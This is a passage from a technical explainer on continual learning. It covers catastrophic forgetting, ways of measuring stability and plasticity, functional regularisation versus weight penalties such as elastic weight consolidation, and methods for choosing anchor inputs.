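# Functional regularisation and deliberate forgetting in continual learning

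## Learning from data that change over time

Continual learning is the training of a machine-learning model on data that arrive in sequence and whose distribution changes over time. Most neural networks are trained in an easier setting, where a developer collects a data set, shuffles it and feeds it to the network in small batches. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error on that batch. Shuffling makes every batch a fair sample of everything the network should learn. Data that arrive over months or years cannot be shuffled this way unless somebody keeps all the old examples and trains on them again. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch at intervals,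 despite the cost.

The same authors define continual learning by two conditions. The data are non-stationary, meaning that their distribution changes over time, and the learning is incremental, meaning that new knowledge should add to the old without overwriting it. The second condition needs qualifying, because only some old behaviour is worth keeping. Functional regularisation helps preserve old behaviour by penalising changes in a model's outputs relative to an earlier version of itself, while deliberate forgetting helps discard it by reducing the influence of old data or old parameters.

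### Tasks, streams and three settings

Researchers usually simplify a changing world into a sequence of tasks, where each task is a set of data drawn from one fixed distribution. The standard toy example is Split MNIST, which divides MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. The network trains on 0 and 1, for example, then on 2 and 3, and so on, without access to images from earlier tasks.

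The boundaries between tasks are sharp here, but in a task-free stream they blur. For example, zeros and ones might gradually become rarer while twos and threes become more common. In both cases, each new example comes from task t with probability π(t), and these probabilities change over the stream. When boundaries are sharp, π is 1 for the current task and 0 for all others. The difference matters in practice because some methods store a copy of the model at the end of each task, and a stream without boundaries has no obvious moment to do so.

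Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, noticed that some methods performed well in one paper and failed dramatically in another, and traced much of the confusion to differences in what the network must do when tested. They distinguished three settings. In task-incremental learning, the network is given the task each input belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, it is not given the task but does not need it, because every task has the same possible answers. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the classes it has been trained on, so it must also work out the task. The table shows what each setting demands for an image of a 3, with average final accuracies over 20 runs from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022).

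| Setting | Question about an image of a 3 | Trained task by task | Trained on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | It comes from the 2-or-3 task. Which of the two is it? | 84% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Task unknown. Is it the first or second digit of its pair (here, even or odd)? | 60% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Task unknown. Which of the ten digits is it? | 20% | 98.2% |

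Guessing would score 50% in the task- and domain-incremental settings, so 60% is poor. The 20% is worse than it appears. It is about what a network would score if it recognised the last two digits perfectly and assigned every other image to one of them. (Task-incremental learning, despite the name, need not involve sharp boundaries during training. The name refers only to what the network knows at test time.)

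### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the kind of collapse shown in the table, in an experiment that *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the first set correctly. People also forget when they learn competing material, but gradually, which is why the phenomenon in networks is called "catastrophic". *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned material, and also found that the models often became worse at telling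 studied items from new ones as learning went on.

Training a neural network on a new task can severely damage what it learned from earlier ones, because the network stores everything in one shared set of weights. Each update lowers the error on the examples in the current batch without accounting for its effect on examples that are absent. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues conjectured in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones, but they do not.

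Interleaved training, in which old and new examples alternate, avoids this. If an update spoils an old answer, the loss rises when that example next appears, and the following updates counteract the damage. Over many rounds, the weights move to a region that works for both sets. The same network that failed when trained in sequence can learn both tasks this way, so the failure cannot be due to a lack of capacity. Replay, which mixes some stored or generated old examples into new training, is a practical approximation.

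A network that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge behind it. French describes experiments in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found cases of deeper forgetting. The common measures of forgetting are based on accuracy, although *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) argues that accuracy scores conflate lost access to knowledge with its destruction.

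### Measuring stability and plasticity

Stability is how well a model keeps earlier behaviour while it learns, and plasticity is how quickly and how well it can still learn something new. An average over tasks doesn't show either one separately. The book chapter by van de Ven and colleagues gives the extreme case, in which a model that has forgotten the first task and learned the second (0% and 100%) has the same average as a model that has kept the first and learned nothing of the second (100% and 0%).

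The remedy, proposed in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), is to test the model on every task after each stage of training. Suppose a network learns three two-choice tasks in order, with the following invented accuracies in per cent. For comparison, the bottom row gives the accuracy of a freshly initialised network trained on each task alone.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
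|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After task 1 | 90 | 60 | 52 |
| After task 2 | 92 | 88 | 56 |
| After task 3 | 70 | 80 | 84 |
| Fresh network, that task only | 90 | 92 | 94 |

Average accuracy at the end is (70 + 80 + 84) / 3 = 78.

Backward transfer is the average change in the score on each earlier task from just after the network learned it to the end of training. The score fell from 90 to 70 on task 1 and from 88 to 80 on task 2, so backward transfer is (−20 − 8) / 2 = −14. A negative value indicates forgetting, while a positive one would mean that later training had improved the older skills.

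*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measures forgetting from the best earlier score on each task instead. The score on task 1 peaked at 92 after training on task 2, so it fell by 22 points. The score on task 2 fell by 8, which makes the average 15. The extra point comes from the improvement on task 1 that was later lost.

Forward transfer is meant to measure how much old learning helps with new tasks, but the literature uses the name for two different quantities. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as the network's accuracy on a task before any training on that task, minus the accuracy of an untrained network. For this network, the differences are 60 − 50 and 56 − 50, which average +8. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the accuracy after training on the task, minus that of a fresh network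 trained on the same task. Those differences are 88 − 92 and 84 − 94, which average −7. Both figures are right, because the earlier tasks raised the network's accuracy on new tasks before training but lowered the accuracy it reached after training. The second measure is the informative one for plasticity.

Learning new tasks and retaining old ones conflict, which is known as the stability-plasticity trade-off. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report results for a network trained on 20 tasks of rotated digits with no protection against forgetting. With one pass through each task's data, final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, they were 43% and −40 points. These figures imply that average accuracy on each task immediately after training rose from about 61% to about 81%, so the extra passes improved initial learning but increased forgetting by more.

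Chaudhry and colleagues also define intransigence, the inability to learn a new task, as the shortfall on that task against a model trained jointly on all the data so far. If a joint model scored 93 on task 3, intransigence in the invented example would be 9. Joint training is a demanding standard, and the shortfall may not reflect only an inability to learn. Even a method that retains everything can fall short of joint training. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, trained networks in stages, kept a frozen copy from each stage and pooled the features of all the copies, so nothing could be forgotten. They compared this ensemble with a model trained in the same stages but on all the data so far, which exposed it to the same loss of plasticity. The ensemble still did worse, even when the stages were random quarters of a single data set. They attribute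 the remaining gap to "co-observation": some patterns can be learned only when the examples that reveal them appear together. A single model with perfect memory might combine old and new knowledge better than a set of frozen copies, but they tested for this difference and found its influence minor.

### Comparing outputs with KL divergence

Accuracy registers only whether the top answer was correct. Two models can agree on every top answer while assigning very different probabilities to the alternatives, and a method that protects behaviour needs a finer measure. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

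KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

The order of the two distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose an earlier model gives two possible replies, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, and further training changes these to 0.99 and 0.01. With the earlier model first, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61. With the new model first, it is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64.

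The gap arises because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. Placing the earlier model first gives full weight to reply B, which that model often produced and the new one rarely does. If the new model's probability of B fell to zero, this version would grow without limit, whereas the version with the new model first would rise only to ln 2, about 0.69. Chaudhry and colleagues put the earlier model first, so their penalty is large when old replies are lost. The reverse order penalises such losses lightly but adds a heavy penalty for new replies to which the earlier model assigned low probability.

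### Three failures that look alike

Forgetting, loss of plasticity and excessive stability can all lower the same average score, and writers do not always distinguish them. Forgetting means that the network learns a new task but loses what it learned from earlier ones.

*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes loss of plasticity as a progressive decline in a network's capacity to learn new information. It cites evidence that networks trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward) suffer this decline even when the task stays the same. The decline worsens the fit to the training data and, as *FIRE* (2026) notes, performance on unseen examples. A network that has lost plasticity may also have forgotten a great deal, so its difficulty learning new information is not evidence that it has retained what it learned earlier.

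Excessive stability also impairs learning of new tasks, but it comes from an imposed constraint, such as a heavy penalty on change. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that methods with less regularisation tended to score better on intransigence, and that plain fine-tuning, with no protection, scored best. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) uses "loss of plasticity" for the effect of too much stability, which is understandable but unfortunate, because the two conditions need different treatment.

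The invented network described earlier reached 84% on task 3, where a fresh one reached 94%. If its training included a penalty on change, the table alone cannot show whether the penalty or the weights themselves caused the gap. Training on task 3 again without the penalty, starting from the weights as they stood after task 2, would help separate the two. A score near 94% would point to excessive stability. If the score stayed at 84%, the problem would be the weights themselves, and relaxing the penalty would cause forgetting without improving performance on task 3.

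### New data that add and new data that contradict

All these measures assume that the old answers are still correct. This holds in Split MNIST, where a zero is still a zero after the network has trained on nines, and in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, where the old sums remain true. Change of this kind is additive, because the new data don't contradict the old. The same is true when a language model trained on English is then trained on Finnish. Finnish grammar doesn't make any English sentence wrong, so a single model could fit both sets of data. Losing any English would bring no benefit, so the right aim is to retain it.

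Other new data contradict the old. In September 2022 Kazakhstan changed the name of its capital from Nur-Sultan back to Astana, so a model trained on news from 2021 must replace its old answer to the question "What is the capital of Kazakhstan called?" Interleaving works well against forgetting but does not help here, because if the old and new answers appear equally often for the same question, the standard training loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half. The forgetting measure is also misleading when the test set dates from 2021, because it counts the correction as forgetting and gives a better score to a model that keeps the old answer.

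Whether data contradict each other depends partly on what the input contains. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato observe that the same input can require different targets in different tasks, and that a description of the task removes the ambiguity. A date does the same for the capital's name. A model can hold different answers to "What was it called in 2021?" and "What is it called now?", but it can hold only one if the input doesn't indicate the date.

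Real data streams mix the two kinds of change. A year of news includes people and places that are new to the model, as well as reports that some office-holders have left their posts. A penalty that protects every old output equally will also preserve the name of a minister who has resigned. If a rule instead discounts all old data equally, the model will gradually lose its grammar along with the outdated name.

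## Keeping the function rather than the weights

A trained network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and many different settings of its weights compute the same one. For example, a network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If training ends at a = 2 and b = 3, the network multiplies every input by 6. Swapping the two values changes both weights but leaves every output the same. Raising a from 2 to 2.5 instead moves the weights much less but increases every output by a quarter. People who use a model see only its outputs, which is the basic reason for measuring change in the outputs rather than the weights.

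### The general objective

Functional regularisation adds one term to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · average over x in A of D( f_ref(x), f_θ(x) ).

Here θ stands for all the weights, and L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data. For an input x, the current model outputs f_θ(x), and the reference model, an earlier version whose behaviour the penalty protects, outputs f_ref(x). A is the set of anchor inputs, where the two models are compared. D is zero when the two outputs agree and grows as they diverge, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

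The book chapter by van de Ven and colleagues gives essentially this formula, but doesn't fix the reference model, D or the anchor inputs. The reference is often the model saved at the end of the previous task. D can be the squared difference for numerical outputs, or the KL divergence with the reference as the first argument for a classifier. Distillation, a popular variant, compares probabilities after flattening them with a "temperature", which gives more weight to unlikely answers. Some methods compare activations inside the network instead of final outputs. The choice of anchor inputs matters a lot, and they may be stored old examples, random patterns or even the new task's own inputs.

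When λ is zero, the objective reduces to plain fine-tuning. Training usually starts from the reference model, where the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so the first update depends only on the new data. The penalty affects updates only after the outputs at the anchors have changed. Because it depends on the weights only through those outputs, the weights can change by any amount without penalty as long as the outputs at the anchors stay the same.

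### Weight regularisation and replay

Weight regularisation penalises changes to the weights, usually through a sum of terms c_i(θ_i − θ*_i)², where θ*_i is the old value of weight i and c_i is an estimate of its importance. With equal importances, the penalty in the two-weight network is 2 for the harmless swap and 0.25 for the change that alters every output. Better importance estimates can reduce such errors. The method also lets a developer discard the old data after computing the importances.

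Replay also works through outputs, but its targets are stored labels, whereas functional regularisation uses the old network's outputs. Suppose the old network gave an image of a 3 a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being an 8. Replay pushes the probability of a 3 towards 1, while functional regularisation holds the output at 0.7 and 0.3. If the old network misread the image, replay corrects the mistake and functional regularisation preserves it. But functional regularisation needs no labels, and it retains the information that this 3 looks rather like an 8.

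Some systems replay old inputs but take the labels from the old model. Van de Ven and colleagues count this as functional regularisation, even when its inventors call it "generative replay", because the old mapping from inputs to answers then survives only in the network or a copy of it. The algebra supports them. If the labels are the old model's full probabilities, the standard loss on a replayed input is

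−Σ p_old(y) ln p_new(y) = KL(p_old‖p_new) + a term that depends only on p_old.

The last term is constant during training, so the two methods produce identical updates. The updates differ if the system keeps only the old model's top answer, because that discards the other probabilities.

The choice of target can matter even when the inputs are the same. In *Task-agnostic Continual Learning with Hybrid Probabilistic Models*, Kirichenko, Farajtabar and colleagues (2021) used an invertible network that can both generate and classify images. A saved snapshot of the network generated examples of the old tasks, which they used in two ways. Replay trained the current network to assign those examples a high likelihood, while the functional penalty trained it to map each example to the same internal representation as the snapshot did. They found that the penalty constrained the network more than replay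 and generally gave better results.

### What the output penalty measures

For some losses the link between output change and forgetting is exact. Let y be the correct answer for an old input, f_A the output before new training and f_A + Δf the output after it. With squared loss, ½(output − y)², expanding the square gives

rise in old loss = average of Δf · (f_A − y) + ½ · average of (Δf)²,

where both averages run over the old data. If the model had fitted the old task, f_A equals y and the first term disappears. The rise in old loss is then half the mean squared change in output. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, builds a theory of forgetting on this identity, which holds for any architecture and any training procedure.

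Störk also gives the version for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models. If the old model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the answers on the old data, the loss on that data rises by the average KL(old ‖ new), the KL divergence from the old model's distribution to the new one's. This is a good argument for using that order in a penalty meant to prevent forgetting.

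The identity also shows which weight changes increase the old task's loss. Suppose fixed early layers turn each input into two numerical features, and the output is a weighted sum of them in which only the two weights can change. On the old task, the first feature has a mean square (second moment) of 1, the second has 0.01, and their product averages zero. Changing the weights by (d₁, d₂) then raises the old loss by ½(1 · d₁² + 0.01 · d₂²).

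| Update | Length | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | about 1.005 | ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | ½(0.25) = 0.125 |

The shorter update does 12.5 times as much damage, because it changes the weight on a feature that the old task uses heavily. The longer one mostly changes a weight that has little effect on the outputs for old inputs. A penalty on plain weight distance would penalise the more damaging update less.

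When the early layers also train, the features drift, and assuming they are fixed becomes unreliable. In Störk's three-layer networks, predictions based on that assumption had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the actual forgetting. The identity in terms of outputs still matched to within numerical error because it is algebraically exact, and it needs only the two models' outputs on old data.

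### When some forgetting is unavoidable

If the inputs of the old and new tasks do not overlap, a sufficiently flexible model can learn the new task without changing any old output. When the data are contradictory, as with the two names for Kazakhstan's capital, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose an input is equally common in both tasks, and the old answer is 0 and the new one is 1. Fitting the new answer completely raises the squared loss on the old task by 0.5. The best compromise is an output of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.125 on each task, and the total of 0.25 is the lowest any single model can achieve.

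When tasks conflict, a training method can only shift error from one task to another. In one of Störk's simulations, unprotected training raised the loss on the old task by 13.94. A method that blocked every harmful direction kept the old task's loss at practically zero but left an error of 13.94 on the new task.

With cross-entropy, the amount of unavoidable forgetting depends on how much it would help, when predicting the answer, to know which task the input came from. If the input already identifies the task, that amount is zero, which seems to be the usual case in ordinary text. Störk trained two small language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, on four domains in sequence. A classifier could tell almost perfectly which domain a held-out passage came from. This implied that some predictor, though not necessarily a model of the same size and design, could have avoided at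 least 97% of the smaller model's forgetting.

### Elastic weight consolidation as an approximation

The best-known weight penalty, elastic weight consolidation or EWC, turns out to approximate a penalty on outputs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed the loss

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

in which each weight is tied to its old value by a spring of stiffness F_i.

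Chaudhry and colleagues derive this penalty from the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. Let p be the old model's distribution over answers for some input, and let the weights move by a small amount Δ. At Δ = 0 the divergence is zero, and it can never be negative, so this point is a minimum and the slope there is zero. The first-order term of the expansion therefore vanishes. (A direct calculation agrees: the term adds up the slopes of all the probabilities, which cancel because probabilities always sum to one.)

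The second-order term is ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. For each input,

H = −Σ p(y) ∇² ln p(y) = Σ p(y) [∇ ln p(y)] [∇ ln p(y)]ᵀ,

because the remaining terms again cancel. Averaged over the old inputs, this is the Fisher information matrix F, and the expected divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. For a network with a million weights, F has a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the million on the diagonal. Multiplying by λ gives the penalty above. Each F_i is the average squared sensitivity of the log-probabilities to weight i.

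Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the same formula from Bayes' rule. They used the belief about the weights formed from the old data as the prior for the new task, and approximated it by a bell curve centred on the old weights. A stiff spring corresponds to a weight that the old data determine precisely.

They tested EWC on versions of MNIST, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved much of the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC it learned both. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari video games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC the total stayed below 1 out of 10. Agents with EWC learned several games but scored lower than ten separately trained networks. These agents also had short-term replay buffers and a few weights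 reserved for each game, so their results were not due to EWC alone. In a replication that kept the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on scrambled and rotated digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs new learning.

### Where the approximation fails

The expansion is accurate only for small changes in the weights. For example, if a model has a single weight z and currently gives reply A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and reply B otherwise, its Fisher information is p(1 − p).

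| Change in the probability of A | True KL, old model first | EWC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.62 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 1.61 | 2.64 |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 4.50 | 0.42 |

The last row is the worrying one because a confident model can reverse its answer completely while EWC registers less than a tenth of the change. The sensitivities are tiny at the old weights, where the probability has flattened out near 1, and EWC measures them only there. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes this effect in image classifiers. When a network predicts the correct class with probability near 1, EWC gives very low importance to the final-layer weights that produce the correct answer.

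Many implementations introduce a different error when they compute the Fisher information. The derivation requires answers drawn from the model's own distribution, but these implementations use the correct labels from the data, which yields the "empirical" Fisher. Chaudhry and colleagues use it and note that it is nearly zero once training has converged, so the penalty can become negligible. In the two-feature example with squared loss, the slope for each weight is the model's error times the feature. A model that has fitted the old task has no error, so the empirical Fisher is zero for both weights, although the true values are 1 and 0.01 (taking the output as the mean of a bell curve with unit variance).

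*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that the EWC penalty, when computed after convergence, was about one ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. The paper's remedy was to compute the importances at the tenth pass through the data, while the slopes were still large. This gives the penalty an effect, but the importances then describe a half-trained model rather than the fully trained one whose behaviour the penalty should protect.

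*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared the common ways of computing the Fisher information on Split CIFAR-10, which divides a set of small colour photographs into five two-class tasks. The network was given the task identity at test time, and the accuracies are averages over 30 runs.

| How the Fisher information was computed | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
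|---|---|---|
| All possible labels, all old examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| All possible labels, 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| One label sampled from the model per example | 83.8% | 817 |
| Correct label only (empirical) | 83.3% | 817 |
| Correct label, slopes summed over batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 |

Any version of EWC is far better than none. The exact computation scores 1.6 points higher than the empirical one, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.7, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established. The choice of computation has a larger effect on the best λ. On Split MNIST, the best λ was orders of magnitude greater for the batched version than for the exact one, although their best accuracies were nearly identical. A researcher who copies λ from another paper but computes the penalty differently may therefore test one that is far too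 weak or far too strong, and blame EWC for the result.

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix causes errors even when its entries are exact and the weights move only slightly. Suppose the second of the two features is always exactly a tenth of the first, so their mean squares are still 1 and 0.01. The update (0.1, −1) now leaves every output unchanged because the two effects cancel. With (0.1, 1) the effects add, giving twice the effect of either change alone and raising the old loss by 0.02. The diagonal approximation gives an increase of 0.01 for both updates.

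Weights in real networks often interact in this way. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measured how closely the diagonal resembles the full matrix, on a scale where 1 means that the two are proportional. The diagonal scored about 0.09, and giving all weights equal importance scored about 0.01. Though crude, the diagonal still reduced forgetting in that experiment. But it loses a useful property of the full matrix. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the length the full Fisher assigns to a small change does not depend on how the network is parameterised.

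Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their own method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. They had added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, as expected. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect on the output, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much harm as the noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values.

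### Measuring the two distances

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, asked whether weight distance is a good proxy for function distance in ordinary training. They defined the distance between two functions by the squared difference in their outputs, averaged over inputs, and found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate it. They then tracked both distances while training networks on CIFAR-10. The ratio between the two distances changed during training. Their correlation was inconsistent, and between passes through the data it could even be negative, with larger changes in the weights accompanying smaller changes in the function.

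They also penalised changes in the network's outputs on 1,024 stored examples. This reduced forgetting more than retraining on the same examples did, and more than EWC. It did not beat synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty that estimates each weight's importance from its contribution to lowering the loss throughout training. Their results are strong evidence against raw weight distance, but much weaker evidence against weight penalties with well-chosen importances. The results come from small image classifiers, so language models need to be measured separately.

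### Forgetting as a change of function

The argument for functional regularisation is that forgetting is a change of function, so training should penalise that change. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defends this view of forgetting, defining it through changes in a learner's predictive distribution. By that definition, deleting stored examples that the learner would never have used is not forgetting, which seems right. But two networks with identical outputs can still differ in how quickly they relearn old material or learn something new, and an output penalty cannot detect either difference.

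Even if forgetting is a change of function, only changes on old inputs count, and the old data are usually missing. In practice the penalty acts on a small stored sample or a substitute, and it doesn't guarantee that outputs on other old inputs stay the same. Störk corrected a network after every update so that its outputs on 24 anchor inputs returned to their old values. Forgetting on the anchors was zero to within rounding error, but the loss on other old data rose by 0.15 to 0.26. EWC approximates the output penalty poorly, but it has an advantage when the developer must delete the old data, because its importances can summarise the whole data set beforehand.

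The conclusion also depends on changes to old outputs being harmful, but some are improvements. Suppose the correct answer to an old question is 1, the old model's output was 0.8, and new training moves it to 0.9. The squared loss falls from 0.02 to 0.005, but the penalty resists the change anyway. The improvement comes from the first term in the identity above, which vanishes only if the model had already fitted the old task.

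A perfect fit to the old training data doesn't solve the problem, because the data may contain errors. Störk trained an oversized model on noisy labels until it memorised the noise, then trained it on something else. Its loss on the old training set rose by 1.99, which any benchmark based on that set would count as severe forgetting, but its loss on fresh data from the old task fell by 3.37. A method that protected performance on the training examples also preserved the memorised noise, and ended with a loss of 22.0 on fresh data, compared with 8.3 for one that used held-out examples instead.

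Old answers can also go out of date. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (Mendez and Eaton, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that moves from a small flat to a larger house, where detailed knowledge of the old floor plan may hinder it. In the case of Kazakhstan's renamed capital, suppose the old model always answers "Nur-Sultan", the new data always give "Astana", and the question has equal weight in the new data and among the anchors. If q is the new model's probability of "Astana", the objective including the penalty is −ln q − λ ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the model gives the correct name half the time, and with λ = 3 a quarter of the time, however long it trains. If the question is not among the anchors, the penalty does not directly affect the answer, and a sufficiently flexible model can learn the new name completely.

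## Choosing the inputs at which old behaviour is held

The ideal anchor inputs for a functional penalty would be all the old training inputs, but a developer who still has those could train on everything again. Practical methods therefore use substitutes that take fewer resources. Most of the experiments described here date from 2016 to 2022 and used small image classifiers. They are dated, but still useful because they show how the choice of anchors affects forgetting.

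### The new task's own inputs

The cheapest anchors are the inputs that the developer already has for the new task. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used them to add categories to an image classifier whose original training images were no longer available. Their network has shared layers and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Run every new image through the old network and record the probabilities from the old heads.
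2. Add a head with random weights for the new task, and train only that head until it stops improving.
3. Train all the weights together on the new labels, with a penalty on any departure from the recorded probabilities.

The penalty is distillation with a temperature of 2, which takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Li and Hoiem found that other reasonable measures of difference worked almost as well.

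When a classifier of animals and vehicles is shown a photograph of a kitchen, its output is useless as a label but depends on the same edges and textures that the network uses to recognise a dog. Recording that output and holding it steady therefore also helps to hold the network's output for the dog steady. This works only to the extent that the new images resemble the old ones. The table gives accuracy on the old task after the network has learned a new one. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs of objects, Places365 is a large collection of photographs of scenes, and VOC is a smaller collection of photographs of everyday objects.

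| Old task, then new task | Before new training | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then VOC | 57.0% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Places365, then bird species | 51.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet, then MNIST digits | 57.1% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

Joint training learned the digits and lost almost nothing on ImageNet, so the two tasks do not conflict. Learning without Forgetting lost 7 points because holding the old outputs fixed on handwritten digits does little to preserve them on photographs. For example, suppose an old output is a weighted sum of two features, and every new image contains the two in equal amounts. The penalty then depends only on the sum of the two weights. Raising the first weight by 0.5 and lowering the second by 0.5 does not change the penalty, but it changes the output by 0.5 for an old image that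 contains one unit of the first feature and none of the second.

Some of the protection in these experiments comes from the warm-up, the second step of the algorithm, which Li and Hoiem also used with plain fine-tuning. When they trained an ImageNet network on bird species, fine-tuning kept 50.9% accuracy on ImageNet with the warm-up and 42.5% without it. Learning without Forgetting kept 54.7% with it and 53.5% without. The warm-up probably helps because a head with random weights causes large, arbitrary changes to the shared layers.

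The method also weakens over a long sequence of tasks. At the start of each task, it records the old heads' outputs again from a network that has already drifted, so errors can build up. Li and Hoiem found that it fell behind joint training on the old tasks as they added more new ones.

### Stored inputs with stored outputs

If the developer may keep some old data, the anchors can come from the old tasks themselves. In Dark Experience Replay, which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, the network keeps a buffer of old inputs. With each input x it stores z, the raw scores, or logits, that it gave to the possible answers when it trained on that input. (A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities.) If h_θ(x) stands for the current logits, the training loss is

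L(θ) = L_new(θ) + α · average over (x, z) in the buffer of ‖z − h_θ(x)‖².

For each new batch, the algorithm draws some stored examples, computes this loss and updates the weights. It then uses reservoir sampling to select which of the new inputs to store in the buffer, along with the logits it has just computed for them. Once the buffer's M places are full, the n-th example in the stream enters with probability M/n and replaces a randomly chosen stored example. Every example so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, which for 200 places and 10,000 examples is 2%. Reservoir sampling requires neither the length of the stream nor the task boundaries.

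The method therefore has no single reference model, because early images are stored with the outputs of a half-trained network and later images with those of a better one. Buzzega and colleagues found that this did not reduce accuracy. A sudden change in the data can still cause errors, because the network's first logits for the new images are heavily biased towards the old classes, and some of these logits enter the buffer. A variant called DER++ counteracts these errors by also storing the correct labels and adding ordinary replay on them.

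Matching logits is stricter than matching probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but produces a large penalty. Buzzega and colleagues chose logits because probabilities squash differences between confident outputs. With two classes, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but the gap between the two logits is 2.3 larger in the second case.

In one test, Buzzega and colleagues used Split CIFAR-10 without revealing the task at test time. Training without protection scored 19.6% and joint training 92.2%. They report that their two methods beat the alternatives in almost all their settings and that the gap to EWC and synaptic intelligence "appears unbridgeable". They suggest that importances computed on early tasks become unreliable as the weights change. Part of the gain may come from combining the penalty with data augmentation. In the photographic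 tests, the algorithm randomly crops and flips each image every time it uses it, so the penalty also trains the network to give the same output for different crops of one picture, which can improve accuracy even when there is nothing to forget.

### Gaussian processes and inducing points

A random buffer wastes space when it holds several near-duplicates. To choose better, an algorithm needs to estimate how much the output at one input reveals about the output at another. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, provides this estimate. For any input it gives a bell curve of plausible outputs, and for any two inputs it gives the correlation between their outputs, using a formula called the kernel. The bell curve is narrow near the training data and returns to its width before training far away from it.

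Describing such beliefs in full requires a table of how the outputs at all the training inputs vary together. Each task in Split MNIST has about 12,000 training images, so its table would have about 144 million entries. Inducing points are a small set of inputs chosen so that beliefs about the outputs there summarise beliefs about the whole function. With forty inducing points, the table has only 1,600 entries.

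Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes*, applied this idea to a neural network. They treat only the weights of each task's head as uncertain. The outputs then follow a Gaussian process whose kernel multiplies the features of two images together, so images with similar features have correlated outputs. For each task, the algorithm does the following:

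1. Train the shared layers, and learn a mean and a covariance for the weights of the new head.
2. Choose the inducing points. Start from a random subset of the training images and try random swaps, in search of the set that leaves the least variance in the outputs at all the training images once the outputs at the chosen ones are known.
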